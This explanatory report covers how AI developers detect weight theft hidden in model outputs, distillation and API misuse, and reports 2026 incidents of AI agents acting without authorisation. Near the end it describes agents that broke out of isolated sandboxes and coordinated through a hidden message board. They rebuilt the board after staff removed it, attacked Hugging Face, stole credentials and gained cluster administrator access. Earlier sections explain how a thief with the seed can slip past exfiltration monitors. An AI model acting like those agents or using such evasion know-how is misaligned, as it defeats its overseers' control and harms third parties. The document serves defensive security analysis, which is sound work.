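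The API server records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks some records at random and feeds each answer through a trusted copy of the model. Since the answer already exists, the verification server can check all its tokens in one pass instead of generating them one after another, which makes checking at least three to five times faster than producing the answer. It then compares each token the customer received with the one the trusted copy would produce using the recorded seed.

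A single mismatch doesn't prove trouble, because the two differ now and then even on an honest server. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order can depend on the hardware or on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one is chosen.

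Suppose the model is summarising a lease and has written "The tenant must give". On the inference server, the total for "three" is 7.42 and the total for "prior" is 7.41. These are so close that rounding on the verification server puts "prior" ahead, which causes a harmless mismatch. If the customer had instead received "written", with a total of 5.10, rounding would be a very poor explanation.

Honest servers reproduce well over 98% of tokens in most tests, though the rate varies with the conditions. When researchers sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and arranged the answers as a tree, about 95% of its points had only one next token. With Llama-3.1-8B on a machine they controlled, the share was 99.8%. Engineers can make a model's calculations fully reproducible, but this currently adds about 60% to the cost of running it. The developer would still need the records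 and the verification server, but checking would be much easier because honest servers would produce no mismatches.

*DiFR* ("divergence from reference"), a 2026 conference paper, describes how to score mismatches this way. The method is also meant to help providers and their customers check that a model is running correctly, since the same comparison can reveal errors and tampering. A developer therefore has a reason to build the system even if it thinks weight theft is unlikely.

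### What a thief can still hide

The developer can calculate an upper limit on the data hidden in an answer without knowing which technique the thief uses. At each position in the answer, the verification server can count the tokens it would accept as honest. If it would accept only one, the thief can hide nothing there, and if it would accept two, the choice between them can carry at most one bit. Adding up these limits over all positions gives the limit for the whole answer.

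A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 200,000 could carry about 17.6 bits. If two tokens would be acceptable from an honest server at one position in 50, and only one everywhere else, the average falls to 0.02 bits per token, about a thousandth of the maximum.

The rule proposed in November 2025 sorts tokens into three groups. A token is safe if numerical noise could plausibly have produced it. An implausible token is suspicious if the model gave it one of its highest scores before random numbers were applied, and dangerous if not. Researchers tested the rule on four openly published models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the maximum while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01% of tokens. The reported slowdown of more than 200 times follows from that 0.5% limit and would turn a two-day theft into one lasting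 over a year.

Both figures are easy to misread. The false-positive rate is 10⁻² per cent, or one token in 10,000. Taken as a plain 10⁻², it would be one in 100. The 0.5% needs some care as well, because it applies to the information that the choice of tokens can carry and not to the size of the text. At about four bytes per token, a terabyte of text contains 250 billion tokens, which could carry at most 550 gigabytes. Half a per cent of that is 2.75 gigabytes a day, so stealing uncompressed weights would take about a year. The 200 days in the table assume 5 gigabytes a day and are therefore a little pessimistic for the developer. (All these sizes are in bytes. Confusing gigabytes with gigabits would change the answer eightfold.)

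The ceiling holds only under certain conditions:

- The records have to include everything that leaves the inference server, and the thief must not be able to alter them. Data that leaves without a record never reaches the verification server.
- The thief must not know in advance which answers the developer will check, or they could use the others.
- The thief must not control the random numbers. Someone who can choose the seed can send information through that choice, while every token matches its seed perfectly.
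- The thief must have no other way of sending signals, such as small changes in the timing of answers.

Meeting these conditions is ordinary security work, but a thief who has taken over an inference server may already have got past many ordinary defenses. The verification server is easier to protect than the inference server because it doesn't have to serve customers or work quickly. It also needs to send out little more than a verdict, so the developer can keep it almost cut off from the network.

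The developer needs to check only a random sample of answers. If a thief alters 1% of the answers, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer. At that rate, in a service that sends 500 million answers a day, checking 110,000 of them, or about one in 4,500, would almost certainly include at least 1,000 altered answers. The developer still has to decide whether the mismatches in those answers are suspicious enough to raise an alarm.

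### Adding up weak evidence

The simplest policy is to raise an alarm whenever a dangerous token appears. At an error rate of one token in 10,000, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would set off the alarm, because every token is another chance for an error. If a developer checked all the answers in a service that produces 500 million a day, it would get about 24 million false alarms daily. Even a monitor that checked one answer an hour would probably raise a false alarm on the first day.

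A stricter threshold would only delay false alarms, because if each check has some fixed chance of failing an honest server and the checks never stop, the server will eventually fail one. A patient thief can keep each answer below the threshold, so the theft shows up only as a slight excess of mismatches over many answers.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that adds up this evidence. It first reduces each answer to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the answer contains any mismatch, or whether it contains one where the prescribed token won by more than a certain margin. The margin increases from each fact to the next.

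The margins are necessary because mismatches alone are weak evidence of theft. On the four models in the study, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. Roughly 10% to 40% of tokens didn't match on replay where the margins were smallest, compared with fewer than 0.1% where they were widest.

The developer then runs the model on a set of answers from a period when it trusts the server, and counts how often each kind of mismatch occurs. A small set could give too low a rate by chance, so the monitor uses a cautious upper estimate of each rate.

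From then on, the monitor keeps a running score for each question. Every score starts at 1. An answer with the relevant kind of mismatch multiplies the score by more than 1, and an answer without it multiplies the score by less than 1. If *q* is the upper estimate of the honest rate, and *A* is 1 when the mismatch occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the multiplier is

*E* = 1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

The number *λ* controls how strongly the score reacts. The monitor chooses it before examining the new answer, using only earlier answers, and sets it to zero unless those answers suggest a rate above *q*.

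For example, let *q* be 10% and *λ* be 10/3. An answer with the mismatch multiplies the score by 4, and an answer without it multiplies the score by 2/3. On an honest server with a rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a thief raises the rate to 40%, ten answers with four mismatches multiply the score by about 22, and twenty answers with eight multiply it by about 500.

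The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and can only place bets that are fair or worse. The chance of ever holding £200 is at most one in 200, however long the game lasts, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching £200 and come out ahead on average, which such bets don't allow.

The monitor raises an alarm when the average of its seven scores reaches 200. An honest server therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of ever causing an alarm, provided that the upper estimates are high enough. The chance that the trusted answers gave too low an estimate is at most another 0.5%. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs and even if the developer checks the score after every answer.

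The 1% applies to each separate score history. A developer that ran the monitor independently on 10,000 groups of servers could expect up to 100 false alarms in total. The guarantee also assumes that later traffic resembles the trusted traffic. A new version of the model, different hardware or a change in what customers ask could alter the honest rate of mismatches, and the developer would then have to measure it again. For a company that updates its systems constantly, that could be the most tiresome part of running the monitor. (A guarantee about false alarms also doesn't limit how many thefts the monitor misses.)

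### Results on four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on two kinds of staged leak. In one, the simulated thief didn't have the seed and couldn't tell which token the verification server would expect. In the other, the thief could calculate the expected token and so make only changes that resembled honest noise.

For each model and setting, the researchers formed 1,000 sequences of 250 answers. Without the seed, the thief set off the alarm in every sequence on every model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. None of the honest sequences set it off.

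Access to the seed made the thief much harder to detect. The next table shows the share of sequences in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 answers, with the leak rate (in bits per token) in brackets.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle leak | Fastest leak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
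| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B, the thief had to leak very slowly to have a good chance of escaping detection. On the other two models, the monitor missed almost everything. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. A rounding difference can change which parts they use, and this might explain why their honest mismatches were three to four times as common and more often had wide margins. More honest mismatches make theft harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't attribute the result to the architecture, because the four models also differ in several other ways.

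The failures seem less severe given how much data a thief would have to send. At the fastest rate on Qwen3-30B-A3B, 250 answers carry about 265 bytes. Stealing a terabyte of weights at that rate, even after 16-fold compression, would take around 59 billion answers. A monitor that checked a small sample of those would examine far more than 250.

More answers help only if the thief causes mismatches more often than the monitor's upper estimate allows, and the test set those estimates from few trusted answers. With 125 trusted answers, a kind of mismatch that never occurred still gets an upper estimate of about 5.6%. With 12,500 and still no occurrences, the estimate would be about 0.06%. A developer has plenty of answers, so a monitor in real use could probably be much more sensitive than the one in the test, though nobody has tested how much more. If a thief's mismatches followed the honest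 pattern exactly, no amount of data would help this monitor.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the older three-group rule, which flagged every honest sequence but raised no alarms against the thief without the seed. The model gave all the thief's tokens high scores, so the rule counted them as suspicious but never as dangerous. Honest noise occasionally produced a token with a lower score, which the rule did count as dangerous.

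This comparison puts the older rule at a disadvantage. The original design left each developer to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues added the policy of raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. (Keri Warr of Anthropic was on both research teams.) A developer that also counted suspicious tokens might well have noticed the thief. The result is good evidence against treating each token as a separate alarm, but it doesn't show that the older way of scoring tokens is useless.

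The sequences for each setting came from the same pool of 250 answers in different orders and combinations, so 1,000 sequences are much less informative than 1,000 independent runs. The test favoured the monitor in that the server handled one request at a time, whereas a busy commercial server would probably be noisier. It also helped the simulated thieves, who relied on the API to report the probabilities of alternative tokens. Anthropic's API doesn't offer this feature, and Google is phasing it out for its Gemini 3 models. A thief could manage without it, but probably at a lower rate.

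The large difference between the two kinds of thief suggests keeping the random numbers on a separate machine and releasing them only when the inference server needs them. Someone who takes over the inference server may then be unable to imitate honest noise. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that this secrecy would survive a full takeover, so they also tested the stronger thief.

### Thefts these monitors would miss

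Egress limits and inference verification both depend on the weights being large, so they do little to protect small secrets such as encryption keys, which are often only 32 bytes long. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the thief without the seed set off the alarm after a median of 14 answers, by which time they could have leaked about 59 bytes. A thief could therefore steal a whole key before the alarm, even with the monitor working as designed. If the thief already had an encrypted copy of the weights, that key could be worth as much as the weights.

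They also don't cover people who have legitimate access. A staff member might copy the weights through a permitted channel, such as a transfer between data centres, and the volume would look normal. The developer then has to rely on records of who opened which files, and on rules such as Anthropic's requirement that a second person approve access to the weights. Two colleagues working together could get round that rule.

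Physical theft doesn't involve the network. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized storage device. Brown and colleagues exclude both this possibility and anyone with physical access to the machines from their calculations. For this scenario, locks, searches and checks on who enters the building matter more than any analysis of tokens.

Developers also keep copies of the weights for training, testing and backup, sometimes on machines that belong to a cloud company. A low cap on outbound data from the inference servers is of little use if a backup server has a fast connection and nobody checks it. The steps in a theft scenario should therefore start from every place where the weights exist, not only from the inference servers.

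*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways of attacking weights and proposes security levels matched to different attackers. Steganography, in which weights are hidden in a model's answers, is a narrow part of that problem. Research on it is unusually precise because the developer can replay the answers and measure what doesn't match, which isn't possible with a bribed employee. A developer that spent most of its security budget on steganography would be defending against the attack that is easiest to measure and leaving little for the others. Distillation is a separate problem, since a customer who copies a model's abilities through its answers needs neither access to the weights nor hidden messages.

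If weights are stolen, a developer may still be able to prove where they came from. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, which are identifying marks in the weights themselves, and found them cheap and reasonably hard to remove. They considered watermarks the most promising of the three defences they examined, ahead of making weights harder to compress or harder to find. A watermark can't get the model back, and someone has to obtain the stolen copy to check for one. That could happen if the thief publishes the weights or sells them widely, but a thief who runs them in private may never be found out.

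## Detecting misuse and copying through the API

Egress limits and inference verification do not stop distillation or requests for help with a weapon, because in both cases every answer is the model's normal output. The developer has to look instead at what users ask for and how they behave.

### Reading the exchange as it happens

The first monitor to check a request is a real-time classifier. Anthropic calls its classifiers Constitutional Classifiers, after the written rules (the constitution) that define what they should block. The early 2025 version judged the model's answers in isolation, which was a weakness because an answer can be ambiguous by itself. For example, "Yes, the second one, but at a lower temperature" could be about baking bread or making a nerve agent.

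*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a conference paper on Anthropic's newer system, introduces an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The system also works in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute screens all the traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a second one that needs more.

The cheap classifier is a linear probe, which uses the model's activations instead of its text. If *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the activations at some point in the calculation, the probe computes

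score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned from harmful and harmless examples, so a high score means the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful exchanges. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to calculate its activations anyway.

According to United Nations University, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final decision gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the exchange classifier. Suppose both produce scores from 0 to 1, and the developer blocks anything above 0.5. An exchange that gets 0.9 from the probe and 0.3 from the classifier has a combined score of 0.63 and is blocked, even though the classifier, which takes more compute, would have let it pass on its own. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier rely on different evidence.

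Most of the saving comes from running the exchange classifier on only 5.5% of traffic. If the classifier added 20% to the compute used for each exchange it read, it would add 20% to total compute when run on all traffic, but only 1.1% when run on 5.5% of it. Anthropic reports that the real system adds about 1% to compute, and that it refuses far fewer harmless requests than the 2025 version.

Customers would not tolerate a monitor that blocked 5.5% of all exchanges, but a false alarm in the first stage only sends the exchange to the better classifier for a second check. That classifier checks only what the probe flags, so the whole system's recall can't be higher than the probe's.

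Real-time classifiers are most useful for the weapons scenario, where the dangerous subjects are fairly narrow and blocking the answer withholds the help. Anthropic has recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Classifiers are much less useful when the harm depends on facts outside the text. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes an app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April, these characters talked to at least 25,000 real users, who had been told that everyone on the apps was human. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

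### Reading the records afterwards

A stronger offline classifier can assess a conversation once it is complete, which helps when the problem develops over several turns. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, Claude correctly refused a request but complied when the user kept asking. In another, it helped with the work over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. A reviewer with the whole record can notice both problems.

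Offline review also lets the developer check past activity for patterns it didn't know to look for at the time. If investigators learn in June what a certain kind of fraud looks like, they can search May's records for it. This suits scenarios that unfold over weeks, such as a long weapons project or a scam that depends on slowly winning someone's trust.

A developer can't review data it has promised a customer not to keep. Anthropic now argues that offering advanced biological abilities safely requires retaining at least some data. This is a real drawback for customers with secrets to protect, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in seeing more, but it's hard to see how anyone could review a month-long project without keeping a record of it.

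### Following an account

The next layer compares an account's activity with its own past, which makes it well suited to detecting a stolen key. The insurance company's tool sends about 1,000 contracts a day, always with the same instructions. If the fraudster uses the stolen key to write 50 emails, the extra volume will probably be lost in normal daily variation, but the change in subject will stand out because the tool has never written a payment demand before.

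The same method works badly for a university whose thousands of students share one account. Almost any use looks normal for such an account, so a thief could use its key without standing out.

To detect slow misuse, the developer can combine weak signs over time. Suppose one biology account in 10,000 belongs to someone working on a weapon, and that this person is three times as likely as other biologists to have a request blocked in any given week. Four weeks with a blocked request multiply the odds that an account belongs to such a person by 3⁴, or 81, raising them from 1:9,999 to about 1:123. After eight such weeks, the probability is about 40%.

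This calculation treats the weeks as independent, but they usually aren't. A vaccine researcher whose subject triggers the classifier in the first week will trigger it in the eighth for the same innocent reason. The eight signs may then provide little more evidence than one.

A group may also use several accounts, and several people may share one. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was building software for armed drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. In another case, more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller shared one account. A shared account's history mixes several people's work, which can hide a dangerous project or make an innocent customer look suspicious.

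### Connecting accounts that act together

If one person uses many accounts, each account may be too small or too short-lived to attract attention. The developer therefore looks for traits the accounts share, such as network addresses, payment details, or long passages of identical text. In two of Anthropic's surveillance cases, the accounts used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides where its users connect from.

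A single shared trait is weak evidence that two accounts are linked, because there are so many possible pairs. A developer with 200,000 accounts has about 20 billion pairs. If one in a million innocent pairs shares a trait by chance, the search will produce about 20,000 false links. Requiring a second, independent trait that one in 1,000 innocent pairs shares would reduce that to about 20.

Many strangers use the same VPN exit, so sharing one is weak evidence by itself that two accounts are connected. An unusual bug that appears in the same piece of code in both accounts is much stronger evidence. Accuracy matters more when linking accounts than when judging a single one, because a wrong link can lead the developer to ban a whole group of innocent customers at once.

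Linking accounts helps in any scenario where people spread their work across several of them, including distillation and organised crime. But a developer can link only the accounts on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that misuse seldom stays on one platform and may involve different AI models at different stages, so a developer that links all its own accounts perfectly may still see only part of the project.

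### What the developer learns from outside

Outside sources can warn a provider before the first harmful request. A company that searches public code for keys could have reported the insurer's exposed key on Sunday, and the key would no longer have worked when the fraudster tried it on Monday. Anthropic pays for searches that look for leaked keys and traded jailbreaks to get this kind of early warning.

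Demand for stolen keys is strong. Anthropic describes criminal groups that do little besides collect and sell access to AI models. A stolen key gives an attacker free computing, and the usage is billed and logged under the owner's name.

Tips also come from people who study an operation's material after it is published. INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence abroad, alerted Anthropic to an account producing material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic then started its own review and found the rest of the network. Developers need such tips because they can see text while someone is writing it but can't follow it after publication.

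Outside intelligence is most useful for finding things that people trade, publish or boast about. It will not reveal a jailbreak that its inventor never shares, or a stolen key that the thief keeps for personal use.

### A grant application about a virus

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus, including its ability to spread and evade the immune system. The application presented the work as civilian, but the planned site was a military research institute.

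The classifier blocked all the exchanges connected with this request. It also alerted investigators, who traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and shared its findings with other developers and governments, but the operator regained access within days.

That response didn't last long, but the block worked. In another case, a reseller's customer asked Claude Opus 5 to help with research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, and after about an hour had a complete grant application, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although knowing how these viruses disable the immune system could also help someone strengthen one.

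An account-level monitor collects very little history in an hour. A scientist with a laboratory and a specific task may need far fewer answers than the non-expert in Anthropic's published weapons scenario. The application shows that serious scientific work can fit into the short sessions that the scenario left out. It isn't evidence that Claude supplied a missing ability, because an expert might well have written it without Claude, only more slowly.

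In two further cases, scientists used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the biology classifier mostly let them continue. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these scientists were specialists working on new compounds, many with possible medical uses. One of them asked Claude to keep the identity of certain proteins vague in progress reports. Such secrecy is not a useful indicator of weapons work, because companies and government laboratories often hide unpublished work too.

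Anthropic has also searched by institution, reviewing 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were "ordinary civilian science", and some had notable potential for both helpful and harmful use. KEYT described the 35 as "potentially concerning activity", which is stronger than Anthropic's wording.

The search can't show how common weapons research is. It covered only activity that Anthropic could connect with those institutions, so it would have missed anyone who hid the connection well enough. The company also hasn't published how many of the 35 belonged in the worrying group.

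Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists in its case studies were doing legitimate research or pursuing a harmful project. Anthropic says it does not claim that they meant harm. The hypothetical example of two scientists with identical requests raises the same problem.

Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases because their users were in regions it doesn't serve. A rule about location is much easier to enforce than a rule about purpose, because the developer only has to show where the user is. But a scientist doing the same work in a supported country might have kept their account. Anthropic concludes that classifiers have to be combined with checks on users and institutions, and that the most advanced biological abilities should be available only to vetted users.

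### Malware in small pieces

For cyber operations, Anthropic's September report describes in detail what the attackers did, but not how any of them were first detected. There is good reason to withhold this, since attackers read these reports too. But without it, outsiders can't tell which detection layer worked, or whether a victim reported the attack.

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who used ChatGPT to improve a malicious Windows program. The actor opened a series of accounts and used each for one conversation, asking for a single improvement to the program.

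Some of the requests would have looked more suspicious to a real-time classifier than others. One was for help debugging code that contacts a website, which thousands of honest programmers might ask for on the same day. Requests about the settings of Windows' built-in antivirus program were more suspicious, although system administrators change those settings too. Tracking each account over time would not have helped, because each had only one conversation.

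The conversations covered the same program at successive stages of development, so comparing them revealed a single project. Code is unusually easy to link in this way because names, structure and mistakes tend to survive from one version to the next. The Hacker News does not report what first led OpenAI to examine the accounts. Outsiders also had a chance to find the malware, because the actor distributed it through a public code repository, disguised as a tool for video games. OpenAI found no evidence that it had spread widely.

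Linking can take days, which is too slow to stop some intrusions. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours.

Users sometimes write down what they are doing. *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a Chinese law enforcement official who used ChatGPT as a diary of an influence operation against dissidents abroad. OpenAI's investigators matched entries to events online, including false rumours in 2023 that a dissident had died.

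The comparison with outside events was essential because people exaggerate in their records. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers OpenAI's threat report of 8 October 2026, in which investigators read the internal reports of a Russian operation in Latin America. OpenAI could not confirm everything in those reports. The operators had asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for, presumably to impress their funders.

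### Copying a model one harmless answer at a time

Unlike the weapons and malware cases, which contained at least some suspicious-looking requests, a distillation campaign may contain none. Its operators want the model's ordinary good answers, so they ask it to fix a program, prove a theorem or plan a task. The harm comes from collecting millions of these answers and training another model on them.

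Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese AI companies, of forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers as training data. No classifier could have recognised the copying from a request alone, because the requests were genuine questions from people who didn't know about the copying.

The next table shows the activity that Anthropic attributes to five companies. The daily averages are calculated from Anthropic's totals and assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

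| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

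At its peak, Alibaba's traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, sent from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent. That is about 860 exchanges per account, fewer than the insurer's contract tool sends on a normal day. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent about six a day, fewer than a student revising for an exam might send.

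A limit on each account's volume would therefore miss much of this traffic. The developer needs a monitor that examines groups of accounts. Suppose that, across honest accounts, an average of 30% of requests ask for detailed worked solutions, and that this share varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An account with 40% is unremarkable, because about one honest account in six is at least that high. But the average of 400 unrelated accounts should rarely differ from 30% by much, since its standard error is only

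10 / √400 = 0.5 percentage points

If 400 linked accounts average 40%, they are 20 standard errors too high, which chance can't plausibly explain.

This works only if the developer chose the group for some other reason, such as shared payment details. If it picked the 400 accounts because they asked for so many worked solutions, their average is high because of how they were chosen, so it isn't evidence of copying. The accounts may also be similar for an innocent reason, such as all belonging to mathematics teachers.

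Repetition and coordination provide further evidence. Anthropic says Alibaba's system added the same text to each request. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group of accounts, which would not have happened if they had belonged to unrelated customers. Anthropic also uses classifiers designed to recognise some forms of extraction, and tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

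The reported scale has grown quickly. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted over 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 accounts. In a June letter to two US senators, covered in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic attributed 28 million responses and almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June to people linked to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the totals from the letter and that report can't be added. It's unclear how much of the increase comes from more copying and how much from better detection.

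### The official warning and the companies' answers

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the advisory's description of the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" and reports that the agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of them. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that, according to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

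Anthropic accuses seven companies, including five of these six. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's report. The overlap gives Anthropic's account some support, but less if the agencies relied on the AI companies' data, as they may well have. Google has published a tracker of hostile distillation, and OpenAI has complained about the practice since early 2025.

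Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The case against the companies depends heavily on logs that only Anthropic holds and on its judgement about who was behind the accounts. Anthropic expresses high confidence in that judgement, but it competes with the companies it accuses, so independent access to the evidence would be valuable.

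According to OffSeq's summary, the agencies recommend monitoring for unusual behaviour and sharing information between developers, cloud companies and services that route requests to several models. Sharing makes sense because a routing service may know who its customers are, while the developer sees only their requests. OffSeq also lists adding noise to a model's outputs to protect sensitive training data. This is a different problem from copying, since someone can copy a model's abilities without recovering any of its training data.

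Some copying involves no account that the developer could ban. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could get that part of its training data without sending Claude any requests. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop the practice. The quick replacement of Alibaba's accounts supports his doubt. Monitoring can still make copying slower and more expensive, which may matter a lot to a developer that leads its competitors by only months.

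### An honest customer with the same traffic

A hypothetical company provides homework help to schools in 30 countries. It sends 3 million requests a day through 3,500 API keys, one for each school. Every request contains the same instructions and asks for a clear worked solution, mostly in mathematics and programming. When a data centre fails, the company's software moves the traffic to a spare set of keys within minutes.

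In volume, repetition and coordination, this company's API traffic resembles Alibaba's at its peak. The best remaining way to tell them apart is that this company is openly a single customer, with keys belonging to one organisation that has signed a contract and pays in its own name. A distillation campaign uses accounts set up to look as if they belong to thousands of unrelated people. A good monitor should therefore look for coordination between accounts that are presented as unrelated.

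Even that test will flag some honest people. A small business might buy access through a reseller without knowing that a distillation campaign uses the same network, and an investigator who correctly identifies the network could wrongly treat the business as part of the campaign. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts it had attributed to Alibaba, so these networks do mix traffic from different customers.

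Suppose the developer finds 2,000 groups of accounts with heavy, repetitive traffic, and ten of them are copying the model. A monitor with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would flag nine of the ten, along with about 40 honest groups. Fewer than one in five flagged groups would be copying the model. If the developer banned every flagged group at once, it could cut off the homework service during exam season.

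Asking for proof of identity is a gentler first response. Anthropic can require it when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. The homework company could pass easily, but someone running thousands of accounts under false names would have trouble. Anthropic's description of these safeguards includes no figure for honest customers flagged or banned by mistake, so outsiders can't judge how well this approach works.

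The identity check doesn't help if the homework company decides to train its own model on the answers it has already paid for. Its requests, name and bank account stay the same, and the training happens on computers the developer can't see. Whether the project is legitimate or misuse may depend on a clause in the contract, and a monitor can't determine that from the traffic. The developer would have to learn of the misuse another way, perhaps from an audit or an employee who objects.

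## Unauthorised actions by the AI system itself

An AI agent has access from the start, whereas customers, thieves and rival companies must get access to a model before they can misuse or steal it. The agent's developer gives it a computer, tools, passwords for shared services and sometimes an internet connection, because it needs them to do its job. When the agent does something unauthorised, there may be no new account, odd location or false name to notice.

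An agent doesn't need a criminal plan to take unauthorised actions. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents were trying to finish assigned tasks in ways nobody had approved. A failure scenario for an agent can therefore begin with an ordinary task and a reason why the permitted approach fails. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the task came from a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other during the attack. A developer knows which tasks its models never solve, so it could watch those runs more closely with little extra effort.

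An agent can also run in many copies at once. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At ten seconds each, one person would need almost five 40-hour weeks to read them. METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents also did things together that none could have done alone, so a monitor that judges each agent's record separately may miss what they are doing as a group, just as it may miss misuse spread over many accounts.

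When monitoring detects an unauthorised action by the AI system itself, the developer has no outside account to ban. It can stop the run and cancel the agents' passwords, but the next run uses the same model. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack when agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. Staff removed the agents' message board in early July while repairing a server, but agents in new runs built another within days. The nearest equivalent to a ban is to withdraw the model. OpenAI had done this by 25 July, stopping all training and use of the model and of others derived from it.

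### Leaving the permitted area and copying the model

Self-exfiltration is weight exfiltration carried out by the model itself. An agent can also leave its permitted area without copying itself, for example by reaching the internet from a test environment that should be isolated or by entering another company's servers.

The difference matters because a model and its commands usually run on different machines. The model runs on the developer's inference server and generates the agent's next step, and the resulting commands run in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox can do damage elsewhere, but the developer can still stop it by switching off the model on the inference server. A program that the agent has left on someone else's server may keep running, but without the model to direct it. After self-exfiltration, switching off the original model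 would not stop the copy.

In the known incidents of 2026, many agents left their permitted area, but no self-exfiltration has been publicly reported. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the three cases. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents took passwords and similar credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

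The two could still be closer than the definitions suggest. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and obtained tokens for the service that stores its secrets. Whether an agent with that access can reach any weights depends on where the developer keeps them. OpenAI afterwards moved this model's weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations. The limits on outbound data described for human thieves would also apply to an agent, since it would have to move the same large file.

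### The incidents of 2026 and who noticed them

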